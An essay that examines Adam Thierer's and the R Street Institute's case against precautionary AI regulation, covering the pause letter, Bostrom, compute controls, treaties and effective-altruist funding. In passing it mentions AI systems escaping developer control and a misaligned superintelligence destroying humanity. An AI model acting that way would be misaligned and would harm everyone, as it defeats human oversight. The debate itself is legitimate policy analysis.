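# Adam Thierer and the R Street Institute on AI existential risk and the AI safety movement

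## Adam Thierer, R Street and the argument against precaution

Adam Thierer is an American policy analyst who argues that governments should leave people free to develop new technology and deal with its harms as they appear. He is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, and has long criticized the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) is so dangerous to humanity that governments should pause its development, license it or put it under global control. His opponents are mostly safety advocates, meaning researchers and campaigners who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments or developers must act before it does.

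Thierer came to AI from telecommunications and internet policy. He was a fellow in economic policy at the Heritage Foundation, directed telecommunications studies at the Cato Institute, served as president of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, and was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University before joining R Street. Thierer (2024) told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that he had also sat on the US Chamber of Commerce's commission on AI. The R Street Institute says its mission is to promote free markets and "limited, effective government". It shares his outlook on AI, arguing on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that America needs no new regulatory bureaucracy and will do better with flexible governance.

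An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer argues that the word "existential" should keep its traditional link to humanity's continued existence, and he objects to critics who apply it to the damage a social media site does to society. His complaint about loose usage is fair, but it does not apply to people who worry that AI could kill everyone, because they already use the word as he would like.

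### Permissionless innovation

Thierer uses the term "precautionary principle" for the rule that a new technology stays restricted until its developers show that it is safe. His preferred default is permissionless innovation, under which people may develop and try new technology freely and law deals with harms as they appear. He set out the idea in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) and restated it for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017). The 2017 paper makes an exception for inventions where someone can make "a compelling case" that serious harm to society will follow. The two rules therefore differ mainly in whether the developer must prove safety or the critic must prove danger. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), Thierer says that precaution treats inventors as guilty until proven innocent.

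Most defenders of precaution would dispute that description. H. Sterling Burnett, a critic of the precautionary principle, notes that it has several versions. He finds a milder idea at their core, that people should take precautions where a new technology might do harm, even if the evidence is uncertain. A precaution can be a test or a reporting duty. Thierer's arguments work best against the version that demands proof of safety first.

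Thierer builds on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasted trial and error with what Wildavsky called "trial without error". Thierer (2013) develops the argument at length in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. On this view, safety comes from experience that nobody can have in advance. People learn what a technology does, including how it goes wrong, by using it. Each failure they notice and correct makes the next version safer, and the wealth and know-how they gain along the way help them cope with whatever goes wrong later.

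Requiring prior approval interrupts this. Thierer, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that no developer can prove that a product will never cause harm. A regulator can always imagine some harm it might cause, so requiring such proof amounts to a ban. The ban also leaves existing dangers in place, since a new drug with side effects may still be far better than the disease it treats. Sunstein calls the dangers that regulation creates "substitute risks". Risk substitution, which means removing one danger in a way that creates another for the same people, recurs throughout Thierer's writing on AI.

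The harm from keeping a product off the market is also hard to see, because people injured by a product can complain, but people who never had it don't know what they missed. In his 2023 study of existential risk, Thierer lists the hidden costs "of saying no" as lost products, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs. He credits the phrase to the astronomer Martin Rees, who helped found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk.

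Thierer draws his examples largely from communications. He recounts that in the 1950s the Federal Communications Commission's licensing policies kept DuMont from establishing itself as a national television network, and viewers waited some 30 years for a fourth network, Fox. Computing firms, by contrast, were "born free". Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to sell a new computer or program, and general consumer law and the courts dealt with any problems. Thierer credits this freedom, and the Clinton administration's decision to extend it to the internet, for American dominance in digital technology.

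The history is good evidence that licensing can protect incumbents, but weaker evidence about safety rules, because the regulations that stopped DuMont rationed broadcast spectrum and favoured local stations and were not adopted for safety reasons. Medicines and aircraft would be closer comparisons, since regulators test them for danger before release. Thierer does cite the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation wrecked the learning curve in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation, but he does not weigh the lives such rules saved against the progress they prevented.

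Trial and error also has a condition built into it, and Thierer quotes it himself. The economist Tim Harford, in a passage that the 2013 article cites with approval, writes that people can adapt only if they trust that they will be able to afford their failures. Thierer accepts that some failures do not meet the condition. He ranges the possible responses to a technology from the most to the least restrictive:

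- prohibition
- anticipatory regulation, such as licensing
- resiliency, meaning education, labelling and other preparation
- adaptation, meaning that people learn to live with the risk

Thierer puts hammers at the permissive end of the spectrum, although they break fingers and have occasionally killed people. He puts uranium at the other end and thinks prohibiting it may be right, because its unrestricted use could cause catastrophic loss of life. So he doesn't object in principle to banning a technology that is dangerous enough, but he doubts the judgment of people who say they have found one.

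### Technopanics and threat inflation

Thierer's 2013 article explains the doubt. It defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, especially one that young people use. He adapted the idea from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's work on moral panics. He thinks these reactions are out of proportion to the danger and are driven by threat inflation, a term he borrowed from foreign-policy scholars. They use it for attempts by elites to raise concern about a threat beyond what a disinterested analysis would justify.

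Thierer criticizes the underlying argument using the example of violent video games. Its premises are that violent games make children violent and that violence will follow if children are allowed to play them. It concludes that children should not play them. Thierer objects that the evidence for a causal link may be poor, that a violent child's upbringing or mental state may explain more than the games do, that children differ in how they react, and that even if games do some harm, parents have milder remedies than a ban.

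He then describes the same pattern in other scares. In 2004 privacy advocates campaigned to stop Google's Gmail from matching advertisements to the text of users' messages. Policymakers did not act, people got used to the service, and by mid-2012 it had about 425 million users. In 2006 a bill to keep social networking sites out of schools and libraries won 410 votes in the House of Representatives but did not pass the Senate. Thierer also identifies groups that gain from scares: news organisations, which sell more with bad news; firms, which market protective products; and researchers and advocacy groups, which find it easier to raise money when there is a problem than when there is none. He later applied this analysis to the AI safety movement and its donors.

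This is a useful list of things to check. The questions about evidence and milder remedies apply directly to the claim that AI could cause extinction. The point about individual differences does not, because extinction would kill everyone. A larger problem with the comparison is that a critic needs a disinterested analysis to show that someone has inflated a threat. Thierer had one for video games, because youth murder, robbery and assault had fallen while the games spread. No such record exists for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across most domains, because nobody has built it yet. The fact that people were wrong about Gmail is weak evidence that they are wrong about superintelligence.

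Thierer applied the argument to AI in *How Science Fiction Dystopianism Shapes the Debate over AI & Robotics*, a July 2022 essay in the magazine *Discourse*. As he restated it a year later, he believes that countless books, films and television shows about murderous machines drive much of the public imagination and policy discussion about AI. In a comment on the Progress Forum, an online community for people who study technological progress, he also endorsed the writer Clive Thompson's remark that "dystopian predictions are easy to generate". This may well explain why people readily fear AI, but it does not show whether the fear is correct, and Thierer does not quite treat that question as settled. In the same passage of the 2023 study, he grants that autonomous weapons pose tangible, irreversible and catastrophic risks, and that some precautionary regulation may be necessary to avoid them.

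### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Thierer took Nick Bostrom more seriously than any other opponent. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Thierer called his work the most important on AI existential risk and its possible global regulation. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that humanity's approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error", because an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

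Bostrom developed the idea further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. His main example is an imagined world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks it was luck that physics made such bombs hard to build.

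Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from acting illegally, the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Because this threshold is well short of extinction, much of what he worries about would not count as existential under Thierer's strict use of the term.

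Bostrom's argument about small groups is partly arithmetic. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and civilization would not survive if each of them could destroy a city. He estimates that halving this group might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because the destructive power of a future technology is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

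Thierer reports that Bostrom "proposes" five control mechanisms:

1. Prevent dangerous information from spreading.
2. Restrict access to the necessary materials, instruments and infrastructure.
3. Deter potential evildoers by raising their chance of getting caught.
4. Be more cautious and do more risk assessment.
5. Set up surveillance and enforcement that could stop destructive acts before they happen.

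The list matches the 2019 paper almost word for word, but "proposes" is too strong. Bostrom introduces the five as things "one could try" and immediately explains why most of them fall short. For example, other people will rediscover suppressed information, and deterrence fails against someone who does not mind being caught. He thinks only surveillance points towards a general solution, and even that would need effective global governance too, because states themselves may have reasons to use a destructive technology. He imagines a version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He also describes how such a system could entrench a despot, and he does not say whether the world should build one. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

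Thierer is still right to see the hypothesis as a serious challenge. Bostrom sees it as a considerable reason for surveillance and global governance. He doubts that the world could wait for clear signs of danger, because the warning might come only days or hours ahead and the system needed to prevent it would take years to build. His position is the opposite of dealing with harms as they appear. The economist Robin Hanson disputes the premise in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage over time, and he warns against designing policy around extreme cases. His objection is probably better than the analogy with past panics, because it bears on whether the danger exists.

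Thierer had begun his own answer by July 2022, when he posted a draft chapter, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, to the Progress Forum and invited comments, though none appear beneath the post. He presented the chapter as a response to Bostrom's "calls" for global surveillance of AI and robotics research, which again treats a conditional argument as a recommendation. The system Bostrom imagined would monitor everyone, and his paper discusses AI as only one of several technologies that might turn out to be a black ball.

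The draft also has Thierer's clearest statement of when precaution is justified. He writes that the case is strongest when harms are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or directly threatening to life and ...". If any one of these features were enough, AI extinction risk would easily justify precaution, because extinction is irreversible and catastrophic. If the harm must also be probable and immediate, most safety advocates would have trouble showing that to his satisfaction. Thierer does not say how improbable a catastrophe has to be before its size stops mattering, and Bostrom disagrees with him mostly on this point.

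Thierer then says that the greatest existential risk would be to block further innovation. This is hard to reconcile with his wish to reserve the term for threats to humanity's continued existence, since a stagnant society could survive for a long time. The claim fits Bostrom's broader definition better, and Bostrom partly agrees with it. He thinks that stopping all technological development would be an existential catastrophe, but he prefers to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

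### Governing AI at home

Thierer does not think AI should go ungoverned. He began a trilogy of R Street reports with study 281 in March 2023, followed by study 283 in April. In *What Policy Vision for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post announcing the first report, he described their common question as whether AI can be made safe without sweeping mandates and large new bureaucracies.

Most of the tools Thierer relies on in study 281 already exist. Courts can award common-law damages to people injured by a product. Consumer protection agencies can pursue deceptive or unfair practices, and regulators with recall authority can have a defective product withdrawn. He adds soft law (standards, codes and agreements that guide conduct without being legally binding), private standards, continuing talks among companies and outside groups, and the pressure of reputation and competition. Study 283,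 as he later summarised it, accepts "safety by design" as a sensible goal and looks for decentralised ways to reach it. He objects to making audits of AI systems compulsory, as in his April 2023 essay *NEPA for AI? The Problem with Mandating Algorithmic Audits & Impact Assessments*. The title refers to the law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects before going ahead.

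This is a respectable programme for ordinary harms. If a household robot injures its owner or a lender's software turns away qualified applicants, the victim can complain, the company can fix the product, and the next version will probably be better. Professional standards can also prevent some harms before release. But the legally enforceable parts apply mostly after the harm, and they work only if someone is able to sue and the maker can still withdraw the product. A court cannot compensate the victims of an extinction, and no agency can recall a system that has escaped its developer's control. Thierer left those dangers to the third report, study 291 of June 2023, where he argued that a global regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work.

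## 2023: the pause letter and the case against global control of AI

Between Thierer's draft chapter of July 2022 and the finished study of June 2023, newspapers and legislatures began discussing the risk of human extinction from AI. The main cause was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies existential threats and the possible benefits of new technology. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

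### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared protocols that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general, and the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that systems already on the market could stay there.

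The open letter also called for changes that would outlast the six-month pause, including new AI regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and official tracking of large pools of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

Thierer replied in April with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who had served with him on the Chamber of Commerce's AI commission. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), they recall hearing at the Cleveland Clinic how AI helps doctors catch strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and they warn that a pause might delay or prevent such advances. They also expect AI to make energy cheaper. They argue that existing law can deal with "actual, rather than anticipated, problems" and that a unilateral halt would help authoritarian competitors such as China.

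Orrell, Thierer and Meserole describe the letter as a call to freeze "deployment and research" on AI, which is much broader than what the signatories wanted. Under their proposal, a hospital could have kept using and improving its stroke detector. The signatories also did not ask for a unilateral halt, but they did not explain how they would get a Chinese laboratory to join, so a pause by American companies alone was a realistic worry.

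Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023) answered critics of the letter without mentioning Thierer. Mowshowitz thought a six-month pause would hardly slow progress, because companies could keep gathering data and refining their methods during it. He supported the pause mainly as practice in cooperation. If he was right, the pause itself would have made little difference either way, and the real disagreement was about what came after it.

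On that question, Mowshowitz conceded much to Thierer's side. He thought the letter's burden of proof was close to a ban in practice, and he accepted that governments could enforce lasting prohibitions only with very large sacrifices. He added that the first six months would not require such sacrifices because the pause would be voluntary. That is too generous to the signatories, who asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused.

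### Airstrikes and nuclear weapons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent some 20 years warning about superintelligence, declined to sign the letter because he thought the signatories were asking for too little. In an essay for *TIME* on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track every graphics processing unit (GPU) sold, because developers train the most powerful AI on these chips. If a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if stopping large training runs required it.

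Thierer's paraphrases of this essay became less accurate between April and June. In April he and his co-authors wrote that Yudkowsky wanted governments to prepare for airstrikes even if these might lead to an exchange of nuclear weapons, which is close to the text. In the June study, Thierer wrote that Yudkowsky suggested airstrikes on data centers "potentially even with nuclear weapons". Yudkowsky wanted allies to accept the risk of nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike, but he did not suggest using nuclear weapons in the strike itself. He had explained this in an addendum on 31 March, where he also supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

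Yudkowsky's position is alarming even when described accurately. He wrote that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He conceded that attacking a country that had signed no agreement would be extraordinary, and the precedent he cited was Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished reactor in Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Thierer's broader point, that controls on AI could start a war, therefore still holds after the correction. But it counts against Yudkowsky's plan, not against the people who signed the pause letter.

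### Would anyone stop?

In his June study, Thierer asks whether global control of AI is practical and whether it could create even bigger existential risks. He starts by arguing that regulators cannot define a risk without defining a harm, and he doubts that countries would agree on which harms matter most. Americans could not agree among themselves in 2022, when the Biden administration's plan for a Disinformation Governance Board set off a fight over how to define disinformation.

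This argument works well for propaganda but poorly for extinction, since governments would easily agree that everyone's death is a harm. They would find it harder to say which systems might cause it. Thierer made that better objection on 14 September 2023 in a debate published as the Brookings Institution's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). He said he had seen no sensible threshold for deciding which models to control, whether based on size, training data or computing power.

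In the study, he mainly argues that rivals will not stop developing AI. American agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in fiscal year 2022, 13 percent more than the year before. The British government had recently announced £900 million for new computing facilities when it set out an AI policy in March 2023 meant to "turbocharge growth". China was also investing heavily. Russia had said it would not comply with a ban on killer robots, and the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel also opposed a ban.

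The spending shows that governments want AI, but not whether they would accept a limit that also bound their rivals. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and shared the Brookings panel with Thierer, described the race as a collective action problem in which developers would all like to be more careful, but a company that slows down alone gives the lead to less scrupulous competitors. On his account, common rules are needed because developers are reluctant to stop alone.

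Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized the pause letter, said much the same six months later. He told *The Guardian* (2023) that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but that "no company can pause alone". He had not expected the laboratories to stop, but he called the letter a success because it had made the subject respectable, and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and Britain's coming summit on AI safety. He still wanted a pause on more powerful models until they met agreed safety standards. This is a reasonable defense of the letter as campaigning, but the laboratories did not pause as it had asked.

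Thierer and Tegmark therefore agree that nobody will stop alone, but they disagree about whether a collective stop is possible. Thierer's own study includes some evidence that it is. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 by the time he wrote, and he calls the reduction a sign of effective international effort. He adds that nobody can tell how much of the restraint came from agreements and how much from the weapons' enormous cost, and he thinks cost would not hold back software.

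### Chips and surveillance

That last claim matters because a limit on AI needs something that inspectors can count. Thierer says drones are "tangible and trackable", whereas computer code moves too easily to control. He quotes John Villasenor of Brookings, who contrasts uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to get, with data and computing power, which are "readily accessible". He also cites a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on ordinary consumer hardware.

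They can, but the signatories were worried about far larger machines. Ted Lieu, a congressman with a computer science degree, told the Brookings audience that ChatGPT had needed about 25,000 very expensive Nvidia chips and that the power such systems use "can be seen from space". Mowshowitz thought that at most four organizations could train anything beyond GPT-4 within six months. He considered training the best stage to control AI, because it is slow and expensive and takes a lot of specialized equipment. He saw almost no hope of controlling a model after its developer had released it to the public.

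At Brookings, Thierer argued that the hardware had already spread too far. China had 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers and the United States only 118. Developers in the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon-180B, which was larger than Meta's best open model, and he doubted that Western governments could do anything about it.

Hendrycks replied that the supercomputer counts were "presumably" for machines built on ordinary processors, which matter little for AI. His "presumably" suggests that he had not checked the list. He added that American companies dominated in GPUs and that the United States had substantial influence over their supply. He regarded models like Falcon as somewhat behind the best, and he took their arrival as a reason to regulate computing power while governments still could. Thierer had about a minute for his closing answer, which the moderator steered to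 transparency, and he did not return to the chips.

Hendrycks made the stronger argument in this exchange. Thierer's own study reports that the Biden administration had restricted China's access to high-end AI chips, and he accepts narrow export controls of this kind, though he expects other sellers to appear and buyers to evade the rules. If a government can restrict the chips at all, computing power is easier to control than code.

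This advantage may not last. Yudkowsky wanted the legal ceiling on computing power to fall over the years, because better algorithms would let developers do more with fewer chips. Each time the ceiling fell, the authorities would have to watch more machines, including smaller ones, and the system would come closer to the kind of surveillance Thierer fears.

Thierer mainly criticizes the worldwide monitoring that Bostrom had discussed, and he quotes an analyst's remark that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk". He asks who would set up, pay for and run such a system, and he sees little chance that every government would open its laboratories to outsiders. The same research can serve good and bad purposes, so inspectors would have to watch scientists constantly, and scientists afraid of losing trade secrets might give up useful work.

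These arguments are persuasive against monitoring everyone, but much less so against keeping a list of large data centers. The third Brookings panelist, the lawyer and economist Gillian Hadfield, proposed that developers register their largest models with a national agency and disclose their size, training data, capabilities and safety tests. Data centers might have to report unusually large uses of their machines. Thierer said in the same debate that he was "all right with certain types of registration". Although Lieu had signed a public statement on extinction risk, he was less keen than Thierer because he thought the government already knew which companies were involved.

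Thierer and Hadfield were thus closer in their views than Thierer's talk of an "all-out war on computation" suggests. But Hadfield saw registration as the start of an agency that would later set standards and issue licenses, and Thierer has opposed licensing throughout his career.

### Broken treaties

Thierer expects some states to cheat on any AI agreement they sign. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and immediately began developing such weapons in secret on a massive scale. South Africa and Iraq ignored the treaty too. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, refused to join the 1997 treaty banning landmines. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

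The Soviet case is Thierer's best, but he acknowledges that the convention had no real means of enforcement. It shows that a treaty is unreliable without inspection, and is weaker evidence against an agreement that includes inspection. The landmine case involves no cheating, because the countries that stayed out had promised nothing, but it still helps his argument. A ban on superintelligence might be useless without the great powers, because a single developer could cause the catastrophe, whereas a landmine treaty can save lives without their participation, since every country that gives up mines leaves fewer in the ground.

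Thierer also thinks that a country that freezes its own AI development while a hostile state continues is exchanging one threat for another, a problem he had written about for years as risk substitution. He quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in 2021 that facing AI-equipped adversaries without AI was "an invitation to disaster". This is a strong objection to one country stopping alone, but a weaker one to a limit that inspectors can verify on both sides, because neither side would then fall behind by complying.

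Enforcing a treaty would also be dangerous. Thierer discusses Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably on behalf of the United States and Israel. He fears that governments will treat it as a model for attacking each other's AI projects and that such attacks could escalate. This is probably the best argument in the study, because supporters of a treaty must either accept the risk that states will cheat or risk a war by enforcing it.

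### Soft law and constant dialogue

Thierer is more open to agreements on killer robots. He grants that some precaution may be necessary and suggests that accords modeled on the chemical and nuclear treaties could somewhat limit sales of these robots. He also sees possible merit in restricting key materials, catching wrongdoers and assessing risks more carefully. He does not favor an outright ban. He says autonomous weapons might strike more precisely than frightened soldiers and kill fewer civilians, although he admits that cheap robot armies could also make wars easier to start.

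For AI in general, Thierer relies on soft law, the non-binding standards and codes he also favors at home. He wants professional bodies to write AI safety standards the way engineers settled the internet's technical standards, through "rough consensus" and constant revision. He thinks small coalitions, such as the Quad of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, could move faster than the United Nations. Above all, he wants governments and developers to keep talking, as Washington and Moscow did over their Cold War hotline. He concedes that this sounds "clichéd and unsatisfying".

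His objection to treaties also applies to this program, because a government that would cheat on a binding agreement has even less reason to follow a voluntary one. The best defense of soft law is that it does little harm when it fails, since nobody has disarmed in reliance on it. That is a fair reason to try soft law, but it doesn't show that soft law would stop a determined state from building something dangerous.

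Thierer also suggests an international AI body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could "craft or even enforce voluntary best practices". The example does not suit his argument very well, because the agency sends inspectors into nuclear sites. He mentions in his study that they reportedly found traces of near-weapons-grade material at an underground facility in Iran in early 2023. An AI agency with such powers would be closer to what many safety advocates want than to a committee of internet engineers.

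Thierer ends the study with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would end within the century unless a single world government took control of all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. Thierer concludes that people can "muddle through" again with practical agreements and continued dialogue.

Russell was too confident that only a world government could save humanity, but humanity's survival does not prove that the danger was small. Even if the chance of extinction had been one in four, survival would still have been the most likely outcome. The Cold War powers had arms treaties as well as hotlines, so their experience is a better argument against world government than against binding limits.

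### How probable must a catastrophe be?

Thierer's conclusions repeat the test for precaution from his draft chapter. The first criterion in that test is that the harm is "highly probable". The test gives strange results if a harm must meet this criterion to justify precaution. If high probability is only one of several ways to qualify, his case against precaution has to rest on the practical problems of control.

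Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 5 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people and another technology has a 95 percent chance of killing one million. The expected loss is 400 million lives from AI (0.05 × 8 billion) and 950,000 from the other technology. Only the second harm is highly probable, but the first has an expected loss more than 400 times as large. Any rule that permits precaution against the second harm but forbids it against the first is flawed.

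A defender of Thierer can reply that nobody has supported the 5 percent figure, on which the whole result depends. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss falls to 80,000 lives, and there are no past superintelligences to show which figure is closer. At Brookings, Thierer called the danger from AI "very hypothetical" and the danger from global government control "very real".

The calculation should also include the risks of the controls. For example, if a worldwide ban halved the 5 percent chance of extinction, it would save 200 million expected lives. But if enforcing the ban added a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people, it would also cause 200 million expected deaths, cancelling the gain. The added risk of tyranny would then make the ban worse than no ban.

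Some people who fear AI also reason this way. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduced parts of Yudkowsky's essay for a community that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. One commenter, "genuinely frightened" of advanced AI, wrote that the airstrike plan made sense for someone who thought doom more than 99 percent likely but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20 percent. Another commenter saw nothing unusual in the plan, given the belief that advanced AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

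Modest measures fare much better under the same arithmetic. A register of large data centers is very unlikely to start a war, so even a small chance of extinction could justify it. Thierer spends most of his study on the most dangerous remedies and, apart from export controls, says little about binding, low-risk measures.

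## 2023 to 2026: the charge of panic and the dispute over effective-altruist money

In his 2013 article on technopanics, Thierer listed the groups that gain from a scare. He later applied the list to AI with Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that companies, journalists and donors all have reasons to amplify talk of extinction, and that this talk pushes politicians towards rules that would block useful inventions. They grant that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue calmly, but they object to rhetoric meant to frighten people into extreme measures.

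### Four signs of panic

The three authors give four signs that a piece of writing belongs to the panic:

- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated references to dystopian films and television, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against the technology
- calls for sweeping controls, such as surveillance of research, military action or global government
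- silence about the costs of these measures

Some of their examples fit well. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, called for a "Butlerian Jihad", named after the war in the *Dune* novels in which people destroy almost all computers. The columnist Peggy Noonan compared developing AI to biting the apple in Eden. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, wrote that panic was necessary and suggested that activists vandalize the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI. Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME*, which proposed airstrikes on data centers, shows the third sign.

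Other examples fit the charge of panic badly. Dan Hendrycks argues that competition among AI systems will favor selfish ones and that people have incentives to give them more and more power. Max Tegmark says that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity because it was competent and had the wrong goals, and he explicitly distinguishes this from the evil machines in films. These are arguments, and a critic who thinks they are wrong needs to show where they fail, but Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote them without rebutting them. Their four signs of panic concern tone and remedies, so a warning could show all four and still be true.

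### Who gains from alarm

The 2024 paper adopts Weiss-Blatt's earlier division of the people who spread alarm into two groups. "AI Panic Marketing" is what companies do when they describe their product as dangerously powerful to make it seem more valuable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described his worst case as "lights out for all of us". In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to control superintelligence and promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing power. "Panic-as-a-Business" is the attitude of nonprofits that want all resources devoted to preventing extinction, and the paper attributes it to the effective-altruist movement.

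Newspapers gain readers from alarming stories about AI. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* reported that an article on the worst AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best.

All this is good reason to distrust headlines and corporate announcements. But the marketing theory has an obvious weakness, because a company that tells legislators its product might kill everyone also invites them to regulate it.

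### Did the panic change policy?

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that it did. They count more than 90 AI bills by the middle of 2023, and nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024. These totals show that legislators had become interested in AI, but not that they feared extinction. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy. Senator Josh Hawley's reasons for proposing licensing for generative AI included privacy and child protection. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues themselves describe such measures as responses to risks "more mundane" than superintelligence.

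They also cite a report for the State Department that recommended outlawing AI models above a certain level of computing power. This proposal is much closer to what they fear, but the department commissioned the report in November 2022, months before the pause letter. Their British example is better. In May 2023 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said his government was looking at it "very carefully". In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce. He had proposed confining the most advanced AI research to a secure "island" and making it illegal everywhere else.

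Monmouth University found that 44 percent of Americans were worried in 2015 that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and 56 percent in 2023. The paper calls this perhaps the most insightful survey, but the panic it describes cannot have caused the increase. Monmouth published the second result on 15 February 2023, a day before the *New York Times* story about Microsoft's unsettling Bing chatbot, which the paper treats as the turning point, and five weeks before the pause letter.

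The paper ends by advising journalists to explain how AI systems work and give less attention to the fringes of the debate, readers to ask what motivates sweeping predictions, and policymakers to act on actual harms and educate the public. The authors expected the alarm to die down, as they think earlier panics did. It had not done so by September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared this with the 6.1 million views of a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. The authors gave no date for the decline, so it may still come.

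### From half a billion dollars to a billion

In its short passages on philanthropy, the 2024 paper says that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, "funneled nearly half a billion dollars" into training people to fight rogue AI. Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Elon Musk was the main funder of the Future of Life Institute until 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it $665.8 million in a joke cryptocurrency. The paper does not total these sums, but it quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who said that donors had "very strategically funded" work on existential risk.

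Politico had already made the money a political issue in October 2023. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of its findings, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate majority leader's work on AI, each had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements.

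Lazzaro called this influence covert. That is too strong for the fellowships themselves, since from 2022 Open Philanthropy publicly advertised for people to work on AI and biotechnology in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks, though a voter might still be surprised to learn who was paying a senator's adviser.

Thierer and the critics cited by Politico worried about the same effective-altruist money for opposite reasons. The critics feared that attention to distant risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies now, while Thierer and his co-authors feared that it would lead Congress to restrain those companies too much.

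By November 2025 Weiss-Blatt was putting the total at more than $1 billion. She explained the sum in a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. Two summaries of public data had reached $500 million and $883 million without the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, and adding it raised them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Buterin's single gift to the institute therefore makes up more than half of the lower total, and giving money to an institute is not the same as spending it on persuasion.

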